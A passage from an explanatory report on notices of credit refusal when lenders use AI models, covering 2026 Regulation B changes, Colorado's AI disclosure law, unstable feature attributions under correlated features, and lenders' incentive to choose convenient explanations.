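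Regulation B changed in 2026, but the changes concern parts other than its rules on notices of refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on April 22 that took effect on July 21, according to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The rule removes liability for practices that have unequal effects without unequal treatment, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. The abstract of the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists the same three areas and does not mention notices of refusal. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association sued over these changes on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

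Some states are adding their own duties. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. That data would not explain the refusal. Applicant A would see all three entries in the table but would not learn which of them had counted against the application.

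Correlated features make it harder to name one principal reason. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two correlated features have equal effects, then for every model that ranks one higher, an equally accurate model ranks the other higher. In its simulations, the order flipped nearly half the time. A lender that retrains its model could therefore give the same applicant a different principal reason, even if the applicant's data had not changed. Grouping correlated features under one reason, such as total debt, would avoid some of these reversals.

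Lenders may also prefer a vague or convenient reason. The blog post *Explainable AI works, but only when we don't need it* (2023) argues that a company has little motive to reveal the real reason for a refusal, because applicants could then make the smallest change needed for approval. SHAP and similar methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction, so a lender could choose the one it prefers. A regulator with access to the model could check a stated reason by changing that feature and running the application again. For example, if A's debt fell to 30% of income, predicted risk would fall from 15% to 5% and the model would approve the loan.
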